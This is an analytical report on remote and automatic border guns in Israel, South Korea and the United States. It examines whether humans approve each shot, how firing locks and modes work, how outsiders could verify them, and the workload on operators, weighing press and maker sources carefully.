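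Israel's latest purchase is instead meant to counter drones on the northern border. In 2026 the defence ministry ordered Hoppers for NIS 6.7 million, for delivery in the second half of the year. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that options could raise the total to about NIS 14.6 million. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had been attacking soldiers and civilians there with small drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. These drones have no radio link to jam, so somebody has to shoot them down.

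### How much time a drone leaves

Small drones have revived interest in guns partly because the alternatives cost too much. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) compares Iran's Shahed drones, which cost around $35,000 each, with interceptor missiles, which cost around $4 million. Bullets cost almost nothing, but a machine gun reaches less than a kilometre, so a gunner has little time to aim and fire.

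A drone flying at 30 m/s that comes into view at 800 metres arrives in about 27 seconds (800 ÷ 30). Someone running at 5 m/s needs 100 seconds to cover 500 metres. The table also lists the distances at which the newest Hopper can lock on to a target, taken from Smart Shooter's brochure *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026). These are the maker's figures, and the distances for drones assume a drone about the size of a DJI Phantom 4, a common camera drone.

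| Approaching target | Speed | Starting distance | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone first seen at 800 m | 30 m/s | 800 m | 27 s |
| Drone at the Hopper's daytime lock range | 30 m/s | 600 m | 20 s |
| Drone at the Hopper's night lock range | 30 m/s | 250 m | 8 s |
| Person at the Hopper's daytime lock range | 5 m/s | 800 m | 160 s |
| Person at the Hopper's night lock range | 5 m/s | 500 m | 100 s |
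| Person who breaks cover near the fence | 5 m/s | 50 m | 10 s |
| Car | 20 m/s | 500 m | 25 s |

If an operator takes ten seconds to notice an alarm, look at the picture and decide, a runner who started 500 metres away is still 450 metres away. A drone that started at 800 metres is now 500 metres away, which leaves 17 seconds to hit it. At night, a drone that started at the Hopper's lock range has already arrived. A linked radar can give earlier warning. Smart Shooter displayed a Hopper connected to one at a trade show, according to Shephard's *Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations*.

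Drones can also come in groups. If seven arrive together from 800 metres, a single gun has less than four seconds for each, including the time to swing from one to the next. An operator who has to approve each target in that time is likely to press the button without looking.

Laser Wars' *The Xboxification of Laser Weapons* argues that by the time an operator has confirmed the target, moved a joystick, refined the aim and fired, the chance to hit it may have gone. Software can take over the two aiming steps and leave the decision to a person. If the gun is already tracking the drone when the alarm sounds, the operator only has to confirm the target and fire. The argument therefore strongly supports automatic aiming, but it supports automatic firing only where even those two steps take too long, as they might against a group of drones or a single one that appears very late.

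Like the argument from missile defence, this one barely applies to a lone person on foot. The hard cases are someone who runs out of a ditch 50 metres from the fence, a speeding car, and twenty people running together from 500 metres, which leaves an operator five seconds for each person. An army can prepare for some of these by clearing undergrowth or adding a second fence, which would give operators more time without an automatic trigger. A gunman is harder to plan for because he can shoot from where he stands, so it doesn't matter how long he would take to reach the fence.

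The consequences of a mistake also differ. A gun that wrongly fires at a drone usually destroys a machine, while one that wrongly fires at a figure near a fence may kill a farmer. Firing at drones can still endanger people, because the bullets may fall on them or hit a crewed aircraft nearby. Even if both kinds of target left the same time to react, an army could reasonably accept automatic fire against drones and refuse it against people.

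### The Bullfrog turret

Bullfrog is an automatic turret from the American company Allen Control Systems. It holds an ordinary machine gun and uses cameras to find, track and aim at drones. The most common version carries a 7.62 mm gun with an effective range of 800 metres, the distance used in the calculation above. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog for a vehicle-mounted air-defence system (Roaten, 2026, *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*). The company also said that the US Army and Navy had already deployed the turret.

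The US Army was also planning a large live test with soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division for October 2026, according to *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* (Roaten, 2025). A company announcement carried in Defense and Munitions' *Allen Control Systems (ACS)* reported that Bullfrog hit all seven drones that came within its range at an earlier exercise in California. That count leaves out any drones that stayed farther away.

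Sources disagree about the human's role in firing the turret. Mathews (2025) wrote that it identifies and aims at drones so that a human can shoot them down, and TechSpot reported that it presents each target to an operator for approval. Both accounts put a human in the loop, but Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, called the system fully autonomous, with a human on the loop rather than in it.

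One of these accounts may use the phrase loosely, or different customers may get different settings. Asked about the Marine Corps contract, the company said that Bullfrog could identify and target people but had "robust software protections" against engaging them fully autonomously, which supports the account that an operator approves firing. The company did not explain who can change those protections.

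The human role matters at borders too, because South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are buying Bullfrogs, and DoDAAM has sold its Super aEgis II in the Emirates. Makers are also mounting the Bullfrog turret on self-driving vehicles. In September 2026, Indian Defense News' *Robotic ULTRA UGV With Bullfrog Turret Showcases Future of Counter-Drone Warfare* reported a demonstration on a driverless buggy that plans its own route. When driving and aiming are both automatic, the operator's main remaining job is to approve the shot.

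### Lasers on the US-Mexico border

The US military has used a 20-kilowatt laser, the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, against drones on the border with Mexico. An operator steers it with an Xbox controller. Westman (2026), an executive at AeroVironment, which makes the laser, writes in *Demystifying Directed Energy Starts at the Trigger* that software guides the operator's hand to "snap to the target". Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, shot down a drone with the laser within minutes of a brief introduction to it.

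A person gives the command to fire, but the machine can block the shot. In AV's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026), Westman explains that pressing the fire button starts a series of automatic checks, and the laser does not fire if any of them fails. The checks include whether the laser has a proper lock on its target and whether it points away from protected zones.

The US military and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, tested part of this in March 2026, when they tried the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. While the laser was tracking a simulated target, a distant airliner on its way to Albuquerque entered the same narrow angle, and the laser shut itself off. The testers had not planned this and were puzzled until they found the cause, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone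 laser test* (2026). The military did not release the test results, but the FAA was satisfied enough to sign a safety agreement in April.

The checks do not address every kind of mistake. In February 2026, border officers fired a laser at an object near El Paso that turned out to be Mylar balloons. Later that month, soldiers shot down a drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection, which had not told the military task force about the flight (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser*, 2026). People decided to fire both times. The soldiers lacked information that was in another agency's flight plans and not in the camera picture, and an automatic weapon with the same sensors would have lacked it too.

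On 25 and 26 August 2026 the task force used the laser to bring down three drones that it linked to Mexican drug cartels. It had judged them hostile because they supported activities that posed a physical threat to US personnel, according to Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026). In the same statement its commander, Major General Curtis Taylor, described cartels using drones to help smuggle people and to spy on his forces. An operator usually has much longer to respond to a drone that hovers and films than the 27 seconds an attacking drone allows. So speed cannot have been the main reason for using a laser, and the task force did not need automatic fire against these drones.

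By early September the laser had brought down 11 drones. CBS News's *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026) cites military officials as saying that drone activity fell by 75% over the same period, which was less than two weeks. The operators may have moved elsewhere or waited. The 11 drones are equal to less than 3% of the roughly 400 that US forces disabled through August, and before the laser arrived troops had relied on equipment that interferes with a drone's communications. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Builds Momentum Shooting Down Drones Along Southern Border* (2026), which gives the total of 400, nevertheless credits lasers with a decisive role.

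Other US systems may leave less to the operator. Hegseth said that in a June 2026 test, a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" incoming threats, according to The Ritz Herald's *Army Laser System Stops Three Drones at Southern Border*. He did not say whether a person had approved the shots.

### Could a gun bought for drones fire at people?

Smart Shooter already sells the Hopper for use against people on foot, vehicles and small drones, and quotes a longer lock range for ground targets than for drones. The ministry placed Israel's 2026 order because of drones, but when Mor welcomed the order, she described the gun as a weapon against both "ground and aerial threats". The reported terms do not restrict the guns to use against drones.

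Allen Control Systems markets Bullfrog for shooting at drones, but TechSpot noticed that the company's own footage shows the turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. Vehicle-mounted weapons are also being adapted to shoot at drones. In June 2026, Sampson reported in *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* that the US Army had successfully tested software for hitting drones with these weapons while the vehicle is moving. Soldiers may soon have a single gun for use against both drones and ground targets.

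One barrier between the two uses is the list of objects that the software looks for. A version of the SMASH sight recognises a drone partly by the movement of its rotors, and a program that looked only for rotors would ignore a person. But software that detects people is common, so the maker could add it without changing the gun. Savage's *British Army to receive new C-UAS capability* mentions that SMASH also has a "drone mode". A mode like this restricts a weapon only if the people using it cannot switch it off. On the South Korean sentry guns, control depends on who holds the password.

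Limiting how far the barrel can tilt down would be a firmer barrier. The Hopper tilts from 30 degrees below the horizontal to 70 above. If a steel stop kept the barrel at least 5 degrees above the horizontal, the gun could not hit anyone on flat ground nearby, though it might still hit someone on a hillside or in a tower. The stop would also make it harder to hit low-flying drones. A drone approaching 30 metres above the gun is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal at 600 metres, and the gun could not hit it until it was about 340 metres away. If the drone flew at 30 m/s, the time available to shoot it would fall from 20 seconds to 11. An army worried about drones would be reluctant to accept this. Smart Shooter's brochure mentions an adjustable mechanical limit only for turning left and right.

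Older automatic defences have a simpler way to avoid firing at people. Their software ignores anything below a minimum speed, which works because rockets and missiles fly much faster than a person can run. Small drones can hover or drift at walking pace, so a gun that has to stop them cannot ignore slow targets. It has to tell a drone from a person by shape, heat or height, and a setting determines which of them it may fire at automatically.

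## Firing modes and locks in the South Korean sentry guns

A firing lock is anything that prevents a shot until a person releases it, such as a switch in the wiring, a key, a password or a software mode that makes the gun wait for a command. A setting that determines which targets a gun may fire at is another kind. Guns with any of these locks behave alike when there is nothing to fire at, but the locks differ in how easily somebody can undo them after the maker has delivered the gun.

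### Where a design can hold back the shot

A remote gun fires when an electrical signal reaches the trigger mechanism, so the most direct lock is a switch that breaks the circuit. While the circuit is broken, neither a programming error nor an animal misclassified as a person can cause a shot. To remove this lock, someone has to rewire the equipment on site, which leaves a change that the next technician can see.

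Leaving the gun unloaded gives similar protection if a soldier has to walk over to load it. The Super aEgis II has a remote loading system, which Army Guide lists as a safety feature. Remote loading spares soldiers a trip to an exposed turret, but it also removes a delay before the gun can fire.

A physical break is useful even if nobody intends to use automatic fire, because weapons malfunction. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a study funded by the US Navy, mentions a semi-autonomous South African cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007 and killed nine of the army's own soldiers. The study does not give the cause, and a physical break would have helped only if the fault lay in a part that it could cut off.

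A key can close the firing circuit itself, or it can send a message to a computer, which then permits the shot. The operator turns it the same way in both cases, but a key that only sends a message works as a software lock.

A password controls who can use the gun but does not ensure that the user considers each target. If a soldier enters the password at the start of a night watch and leaves the gun unlocked until morning, that single entry unlocks it for use against everyone who approaches that night. To keep a human in the loop, the gun must also wait for a separate command before firing at each target.

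Whether the gun waits for a human is usually a matter of software. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons at the Defense Department, told CBS that removing the human takes only "a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Are We Headed to a Future With Autonomous Robot Soldiers?* That is believable for a gun that already tracks and aims by itself, though making sure it fires only at the right people is much harder.

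Limits on zone, time and target type restrict automatic fire without preventing it. For example, a gun limited to a 60-degree arc and a range of 500 metres covers about 0.13 square kilometres. If somebody changes the settings to a full circle and 1 km, it covers 3.1 square kilometres, 24 times as much. A zone setting limits only which targets the gun fires at, so bullets that miss can still travel beyond the zone. Time limits work only if patrols and farmers know the hours, and limits on target type depend on software that may have to identify a target from only a few pixels.

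| Lock | Effect while it holds | How somebody could change it after delivery | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in the firing circuit | No current reaches the trigger | Rewire the equipment by hand | Altered wiring |
| Key | Breaks the circuit or makes a computer refuse to fire | Copy the key or leave it turned | Little or none |
| Password | Keeps out users who do not have it | Share it, reset it or leave the gun unlocked | A log entry, if the system keeps a log |
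| Software mode | The gun waits for a command | Select another mode or install new software, perhaps over a network | A log entry or a changed program |
| Limits on zone, time or target | The gun rejects targets outside the limits | Enter new values | A log entry |

The table describes how such locks generally work. Neither DoDAAM nor Samsung appears to have published enough about its gun's wiring or software to show exactly what stops the gun from firing.

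### How the Super aEgis II got three modes

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that DoDAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step by itself. The turret had a speech interface to question and warn the people it detected before firing. Prospective users reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DoDAAM then revised the system to offer its three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop.

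With a human in the loop, the operator has to enter a password and then give a command to fire. An operator on the loop can only override the turret, which is a much weaker safeguard. According to StrategyPage (2020), the turret fires bursts of four or five rounds. A heavy machine gun fires roughly eight rounds a second, so a burst lasts about half a second and ends before most people could react to the first shot. The operator can prevent a mistaken first burst only by noticing the mistake while the turret is still tracking or issuing its warning.

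The length of the warning therefore matters, but the published descriptions do not include a waiting time. According to StrategyPage, people can hear the turret's loudspeaker from 3 km away. Sound takes nearly nine seconds to travel that far, and a microphone on the turret probably would not pick up a spoken answer. At that distance, the person would have to respond by stopping or turning back, and the software would have to recognise that as compliance.

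DoDAAM's revision added safeguards for customers who feared mistakes, but kept automatic fire as one of the turret's selectable modes. DoDAAM's reasons are not on record, but it may have wanted one product to suit both cautious and less cautious buyers. Army Guide's specification still lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" but doesn't explain the safety. It also lists a simple way to switch to manual operation in an emergency, which suggests that the turret normally does at least some of its work automatically.

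Nearly all of this history comes from Simon Parkin's 2015 article for the BBC. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite it for the modes, the exports and the users' choices, so their survey does not independently confirm what DoDAAM told him. The claim about the original design is fairly easy to believe because it was awkward for a South Korean arms maker to admit. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) quotes Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, as saying that the South Koreans "got a lot of bad press" about killer robots on their border.

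DoDAAM's statement that all users had chosen to keep a human in the loop deserves more caution. It protects the reputation of the company and its customers, and Boulanin and Verbruggen do not quote a customer who confirms it. It also covers only the users of 2015, not anyone who has bought the turret or changed its settings since.

The accounts also do not make clear who can change the mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the users "configured" their turrets, which suggests that an army can choose the mode itself. StrategyPage reports that most safety features can be modified at the customer's request, so the maker may have to do the work. This matters in a crisis because a commander who can change the setting could switch to automatic fire quickly, while a change that needs DoDAAM's engineers would take longer and leave records such as orders and invoices.

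### The turrets in Qatar and the Emirates

DoDAAM has reportedly exported the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it protects air bases and some critical infrastructure. Boulanin and Verbruggen label both countries as alleged users on their map and do not give the number of turrets or name the sites. StrategyPage refers only to "several Persian Gulf nations" and reports that people have entered the prohibited zones around exported turrets a few times, but does not describe what happened to them.

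Automatic fire against people is difficult to use at an air base because pilots, mechanics, delivery drivers and guards all have reasons to be there, and some will occasionally walk where they should not. A gun set to fire at everyone in view would soon kill an employee. Qatar and the Emirates would therefore have had a strong practical reason to require human approval, whatever they thought about the ethics of automatic weapons, which makes DoDAAM's statement about its users more plausible.

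South Korea's use of the turret is less certain. StrategyPage reports that DoDAAM and the South Korean military tested it extensively in automatic mode, mainly to see whether its sensors could detect people, and that the army bought most of the turrets for the DMZ. It names no source for either claim. *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a web page for American veterans of the zone, quotes DoDAAM's vice-president, Park Sung-ho, telling Reuters that robots could replace soldiers there. He presented this as a possibility, which suggests that the turret was not yet guarding the zone when he spoke. The page does not date the remark, so the army may have bought the turret later.

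### Could the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

The dispute about Samsung's gun goes back to its unveiling in 2006. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported that the Commerce Ministry had announced a robot that could fire a machine gun or rubber bullets and sound an alarm when it detected suspicious movement. This wording could describe either a gun that fires by itself or one that a soldier fires after hearing the alarm. Engadget's *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (2006) pointed readers to a video of the robot shooting, but a video of the gun cannot show whether a soldier fired it unless it also shows the control room.

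*A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, described software that distinguished humans from animals and a gun that could fire "if necessary". Also in 2007, Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from the word "should" that the robot was able to make the decision. The word is weak evidence for this, because an engineer could say the same thing to explain why the team had built a gun that always required a person's decision to fire.

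Samsung also told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. This is the most specific public description of a lock on the SGR-A1. It does not show whether the key physically broke the firing circuit, or whether the gun had another mode in which it could fire without anyone pressing the button.

Lin and colleagues were much more definite in 2008. They wrote that either a soldier could fire the SGR-A1 or the robot could do so in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". But their description of the gun gives no source for this and doesn't suggest that they had examined one. Elsewhere in the study, they wrote that no weapon in the field had full autonomy "in a wide context", and that many relied on human supervision to fire. The two statements are compatible if the SGR-A1 had an automatic mode that the army did not use, or if Lin and colleagues considered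 a fixed gun too narrow a case to count.

When trials of the gun began in 2010, Samsung's spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Army Technology, using a report by the Yonhap news agency, also described an operator ordering the gun to fire. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* reported that Samsung's sales literature called the weapon a "remote controlled system". Samsung Techwin listed the weapon station as optional, so a buyer could have the cameras without a gun.

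Samsung had an obvious incentive to deny building a killer robot. Velez-Green argues that neither the company nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode even if the gun had one. If so, a denial is little evidence either way. Human Rights Watch campaigns against autonomous weapons and so had the opposite incentive, yet a 2012 caption on its website described the robot as firing "if a human grants the command" and called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon. The Tribune-Review, an American newspaper, reported Samsung's position that a person in a remote bunker had to decide whether to fire, along with experts' suggestion that somebody could alter the robot to decide by itself.

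Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 finding that the SGR-A1 could reportedly only alert an operator is weak as independent evidence. Their footnote for the passage on how the SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech engage targets cites a 2007 Jane's Defence Weekly article headlined "IDF deploys sentry tech on Gaza border". Judging by the headline, the article is about the Israeli gun. It may mention the Korean one, but it was published three years before the 2010 trial.

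Velez-Green lists The Atlantic, the BBC, NBC and other outlets that reported that the SGR-A1 could fire automatically. Their sources matter more than their number, because several may have repeated the 2008 study or earlier press reports. OhmyNews repeated the claim as recently as 2026, in a column that cited press reports from 2007 and the study by Lin and colleagues.

There is good evidence that operators controlled the guns in the 2010 trial. It comes from Samsung, from reports based on information from Korean officials, and from a group with no wish to help Samsung. It is still unclear whether the SGR-A1 also had an automatic mode. An early version may well have had one that Samsung removed or disabled before the trial. That would explain why Lin and colleagues and Huh could describe the gun so differently without either being wrong, but no published document confirms it.

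The OhmyNews columnist considers this dispute secondary and sees the real danger in the rule that anyone entering the zone is an enemy. The rule is less dangerous if an operator has a chance to see that a lost farmer is harmless. But the columnist is right that human approval does not make it safe, since an operator who has learned to treat everyone in the zone as hostile may not look for signs that someone is harmless.

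### Where the SGR-A1 was deployed

According to a 2006 Engadget report, the South Korean government originally expected to buy 1,000 of the guns, at $200,000 each, for the northern border, the coasts and military airfields. The order would have cost $200 million.

The order seems to have had problems early on. According to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), South Korea halted plans to replace guards along parts of the DMZ after a year-long test that ended in autumn 2007. The sensors had failed to detect refugees and North Korean soldiers trying to cross, and the people involved began looking at foreign equipment. The article gives no source for this. If it is right, Lin and colleagues' 2008 statement that armed sentry robots "are used in South Korea" was premature.

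The best-documented deployment is the 2010 trial. On 13 July a defence ministry spokesman told reporters that the military had been "testing such robots along the border" but declined to give details, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010). Yonhap reported that the trial was at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ and that each unit cost 400 million won (about $330,000), 65% more than the price Engadget had reported in 2006.

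Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* also reported that the gun was inside the zone, and described the trial as a test of whether wider deployment would be practical. Stars and Stripes reported that the guns were just outside the zone's southern boundary, with operators in a nearby command centre, and that the experiment would run until the end of the year. Officials would not tell the newspaper how many guns there were or exactly where they stood.

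Boulanin and Verbruggen, by contrast, write that the SGR-A1 was never in the DMZ. They cite the Stars and Stripes article "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ" as a source for experimental use in Iraq and Afghanistan, but do not mention the trial in Korea that it reported.

It is therefore well established that a trial took place at the border in 2010, but its position relative to the line is unclear. The evidence for a lasting deployment is much weaker. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that multiple units were "reported to now be operational", but two years later Boulanin and Verbruggen listed the gun as retired. They do not explain when or why the army stopped using it. The poor sensors in the earlier test and the rising price are possible reasons, but neither is recorded as the cause.

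### Absent, locked or unused

People who argue about whether a gun is autonomous often mean different things. The installed gun may be unable to select a person and fire without a command. It may have this capability, but locked until somebody releases a switch, enters a code or gets the maker to change the software. Or the capability may be unlocked but unused, so that the gun could fire automatically as soon as an authorised user chose that mode.

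Taken literally, Huh's statement that the SGR-A1 "cannot automatically fire" means that the gun lacks this capability, but he may have meant only that it could not do so in the configuration Samsung supplied. *DMZ Tech & Robots* calls it more of a remotely operated weapon than a robot, but adds that somebody could program it to automatically engage anyone coming from the north. Both descriptions can be correct, because a software update could add a capability that the gun now lacks.

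Boulanin and Verbruggen say the password on the Super aEgis II unlocks firing when a human is in the loop. They do not describe anything that prevents an authorised user from choosing one of the other two modes. The password may therefore keep a stranger from firing the turret while still letting its owner set it to fire automatically. If DoDAAM's account of its customers is right, they did not use automatic fire, but it is unclear whether that mode was also locked on their turrets.

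An army could make the lock much stronger by buying software without an automatic mode, or by wiring the trigger so that an operator has to hold down a switch for every burst. Either change would remove an option the army might want if attackers overwhelmed its operators. Velez-Green considers that option valuable because, he argues, guns able to fire without waiting for permission would deter a North Korean attack better than guns that must wait. A secret automatic mode would do little to deter an attack, however, unless North Korea suspected that it existed.

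### What an outside inspector could check

If a government invited inspectors to confirm that its border guns cannot fire without a human command, the inspectors would learn very little from looking at the guns, because the firing mode is not visible from the outside.

A switch in the firing circuit would be the easiest lock to check. The inspectors could unload the gun, open the switch, have an operator order a shot and measure whether any current reached the trigger. They could also follow the wire to make sure it did not pass through a computer. The Super aEgis II may not allow such a simple test because it normally receives commands over a wired network. The command to fire presumably travels as data to a computer that works the trigger. Army Guide's listing does not mention a separate firing cable.

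Testing the gun's behaviour would help inspectors find faults. If they sent people or dummies past an unloaded turret 300 times and it never tried to fire without a command, they could be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 1% of cases under the same conditions. But the result would apply only to the mode they had tested, and the owner could select another mode after they left.

To rule out a hidden mode, inspectors would have to read the program. Lin and colleagues point out that teams write programs with millions of lines of code and that no single programmer knows every line. A sentry gun may need far less code, but the inspectors would still have to find every path that leads to the trigger. They would also have to confirm that the gun contained the code they had read. They could do this by computing a digital fingerprint of the installed program, a short string of characters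 that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had replaced the program up to that moment, but it would not reveal a changed setting stored in another file.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. A log that the owner cannot secretly edit could record every change of mode, every command to fire and every shot. Inspectors could then look for shots fired without a command. They could also seal the computer and compare its fingerprint on later visits. These measures would make cheating easier to discover afterwards, but they would not stop a commander from switching modes during an attack. An army would also have to show outsiders software and records that could help an enemy defeat its defences. South Korean officials would be unlikely to agree to that, since in 2010 they would not tell journalists where the guns were. No public account describes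 an outside inspection of either South Korean gun.

Staffing might be easier to check than software. If a turret is loaded and active while nobody is at any console that controls it, no one can approve a shot, so the turret is either only watching or able to fire by itself. An unannounced visit to the control room could reveal this without an inspection of the code. Finding operators there would be less informative, because they might be there to approve each shot or only to watch the turret fire.

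## Remote operators on the Gaza boundary

Israel's guns around Gaza are the best public example of how soldiers operate such weapons day to day, because the Israeli army has let reporters into the control rooms. Most of what the reporters learned comes from the army itself, and none of them describes seeing a real shot fired.

Rafael, the Israeli state-owned company that makes the weapon, sells it as Sentry Tech. The army calls it Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-fires", and English-language reports call it See-Shoot, Spot and Strike or Spot and Shoot.

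### The gun towers

The idea dates from Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005. Gabi Ashkenazi, then the army's outgoing deputy chief of staff, expected the army to lose the depth of territory that had given it warning of attacks. He wanted live pictures to provide that warning instead, according to an interview quoted by Defense Industry Daily. A lookout who spots someone 1,500 metres from the fence has 18 minutes before that person reaches it at walking pace.

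*Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007) reported that the system was in the last stages of testing that June. The army phased it in during 2008, according to Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010). The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* says operators at first used it only to watch and could not open fire until later.

Each tower is an unmanned armoured pillbox about 4.6 metres tall and 1.8 metres across. The top opens to reveal a machine gun and its camera. Defense News (2007), citing the army's weekly journal, reported that a fibre-optic cable connected each gun to a remote operator and a command centre. The army was also considering adding anti-tank missiles, which would have extended the tower's range from nearly 1,500 metres to several kilometres. StrategyPage lists ranges of 2,000 metres for the 12.7 mm gun and 800 metres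 for the 7.62 mm gun.

The army has not published the number of towers. StrategyPage estimated in 2008 that 16 or 17 could cover the 51 km boundary, or about one every 3 km. That fits Haaretz's description of a tower "every few kilometers", but The National reported one every few hundred metres. At 400-metre intervals there would be more than 120.

Two other reports support the lower number. Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) describes gun consoles at all four battalion command centres along the boundary. Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* mentions five of the systems at one command centre during the attack of 7 October 2023. If all four centres had five guns each, the total would be 20. This estimate is rough because the reports describe the boundary thirteen years apart, but a total of about 20 is much more plausible than one above 100.

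Casualty figures are even less certain. The army refused to tell Haaretz how many people its operators had shot, and the newspaper put the number at apparently several dozen by July 2010. StrategyPage (2010) also reported dozens killed. In March 2010, Haaretz had reported dozens of people hit after lookouts identified them, which could include people shot by other forces. Some of the later figures for the guns may come from that broader count. The National reported that the army had admitted using the system to kill at least two Palestinians in December 2009, several hundred metres inside the fence. None of these reports distinguishes armed from unarmed people.

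### From a sighting to a shot

At the Nahal Oz base in 2016, each lookout watched three screens with five views on each, according to NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016). If she divided her attention equally, each view would get four seconds a minute. When somebody came too close to the fence, she marked the place with a red diamond, which set off a siren and sent the position up the chain of command or to soldiers in the field. A person therefore decided when to raise the alarm, whereas software does so on South Korea's newer cameras.

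The guns were also part of a wider sensor network. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) lists ground sensors, crewed aircraft and remotely controlled aircraft. When fog made the camera pictures useless, the lookouts switched to radar. It is unclear from the reports whether a commander could approve a shot on radar alone.

Major Uri Avital, an officer in the army's field intelligence corps, explained the next steps to Haaretz. The lookout reports what she sees, and her shift commander comes to look at the screen. If the shift commander thinks the sighting is serious, she passes it to the battalion's operations room. The battalion commander or his deputy then decides whether the person is a target and whether to fire. The army calls this judgment "incriminating" the person.

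A qualified lookout sits down at the gun console only after an order. She aims with a joystick and fires by pressing a button. An officer in the next room controls one of the gun's two safety catches, so the lookout cannot fire alone. This is a better safeguard than a password she could enter herself, though Haaretz does not explain whether the officer's catch cuts the firing circuit or only sends a signal to a computer.

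According to Avital, the commander sometimes has the tower opened as a threat, or orders the operator to fire near the person rather than directly at them.

According to Haaretz, the procedure for authorising fire takes less than two minutes. In 2010 Israel enforced a closed strip up to 300 metres deep on the Gaza side of the fence. Crossing 300 metres takes about three and a half minutes at a walking pace of 5 km/h, which leaves time for approval, but only one minute at a run of 5 m/s. If approval took the full two minutes, the lookout would have to start the procedure before a runner entered the strip, which was often possible because the cameras covered roughly a mile inside Gaza.

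Operators needed at least a year's experience in the area before taking a one-week course on the gun. Each learned to recognise the people who lived near her stretch of fence, and to judge from their walk and what they carried whether they might be dangerous. This local knowledge, which a thermal camera cannot supply, can prevent mistakes, but an outsider cannot easily check it. For example, a soldier at a border post told NPR's reporter that a man sitting in an olive grove with a motorcycle belonged to Hamas, but the report doesn't give the soldier's reason.

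### Who has to agree

In the Gaza control rooms, one console served several guns, whereas South Korea's SGR-A1 reportedly needed an operator and a commander for each gun. The Israeli system needs fewer people to fire the guns because the lookouts have already done the watching, but the console becomes a bottleneck if people approach several towers at once.

Rafael's Fire Weaver network connects many sensors and weapons, and its software assigns each target to the most suitable weapon. The sensor operator, the weapon operator and a battalion command post must all approve before the weapon fires. A Rafael representative said the sequence takes five seconds because nobody has to talk over the radio (Cranny-Evans, *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system*). The army ordered Fire Weaver for its armoured brigades, and there is no public sign that it controls the Gaza towers.

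| System | People who must act or agree | Weapons per operator | Time | Origin of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Tech | Battalion commander or deputy, gun operator, officer at the second safety catch | Several | Under 2 minutes | Haaretz, partly from an army officer |
| SGR-A1 | Operator and commander | One | Not given | A report cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen |
| Fire Weaver | Sensor operator, weapon operator, battalion command post | Not given | 5 seconds | Rafael, in Cranny-Evans |

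The five seconds are hard to interpret without knowing when the count starts. If the sensor operator has watched a figure for ten minutes and the count starts when she sends the target to the network, five seconds may be enough for the others to confirm it. If the count starts at detection, three people have to form a judgment within five seconds.

Extra approvals also help less than one might expect. Suppose a lookout mistakes a farmer for a gunman, and two people check her report, each of whom would miss the mistake 10% of the time. If they check separately, using different information, both will miss it only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), but if the second trusts the first, the mistake will still get through 10% of the time. Fire Weaver could come closer to 1% when the weapon has its own view of the target, but people looking at the same grey shape from the same camera are likely to make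 the same mistake.

### When one operator has too many guns

If one operator handles six guns, each gun produces ten alerts an hour, and each alert takes 45 seconds to check, the operator would spend 45 minutes of every hour checking 60 alerts. With ten guns, the checks would take 75 minutes an hour, which is more than one operator can do.

Alerts start to wait well before the operator's hour is full, because they do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes 45 seconds to check, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of load × 45 ÷ (2 × (1 − load)) seconds before the operator looks at a new one, where load is the share of the operator's time spent checking alerts.

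| Guns | Work per hour | Load | Average wait for a new alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 minutes | 25% | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 50% | 23 seconds |
| 6 | 45 minutes | 75% | 68 seconds |
| 7 | 52.5 minutes | 87.5% | 158 seconds |
| 10 | 75 minutes | 125% | Grows without limit |

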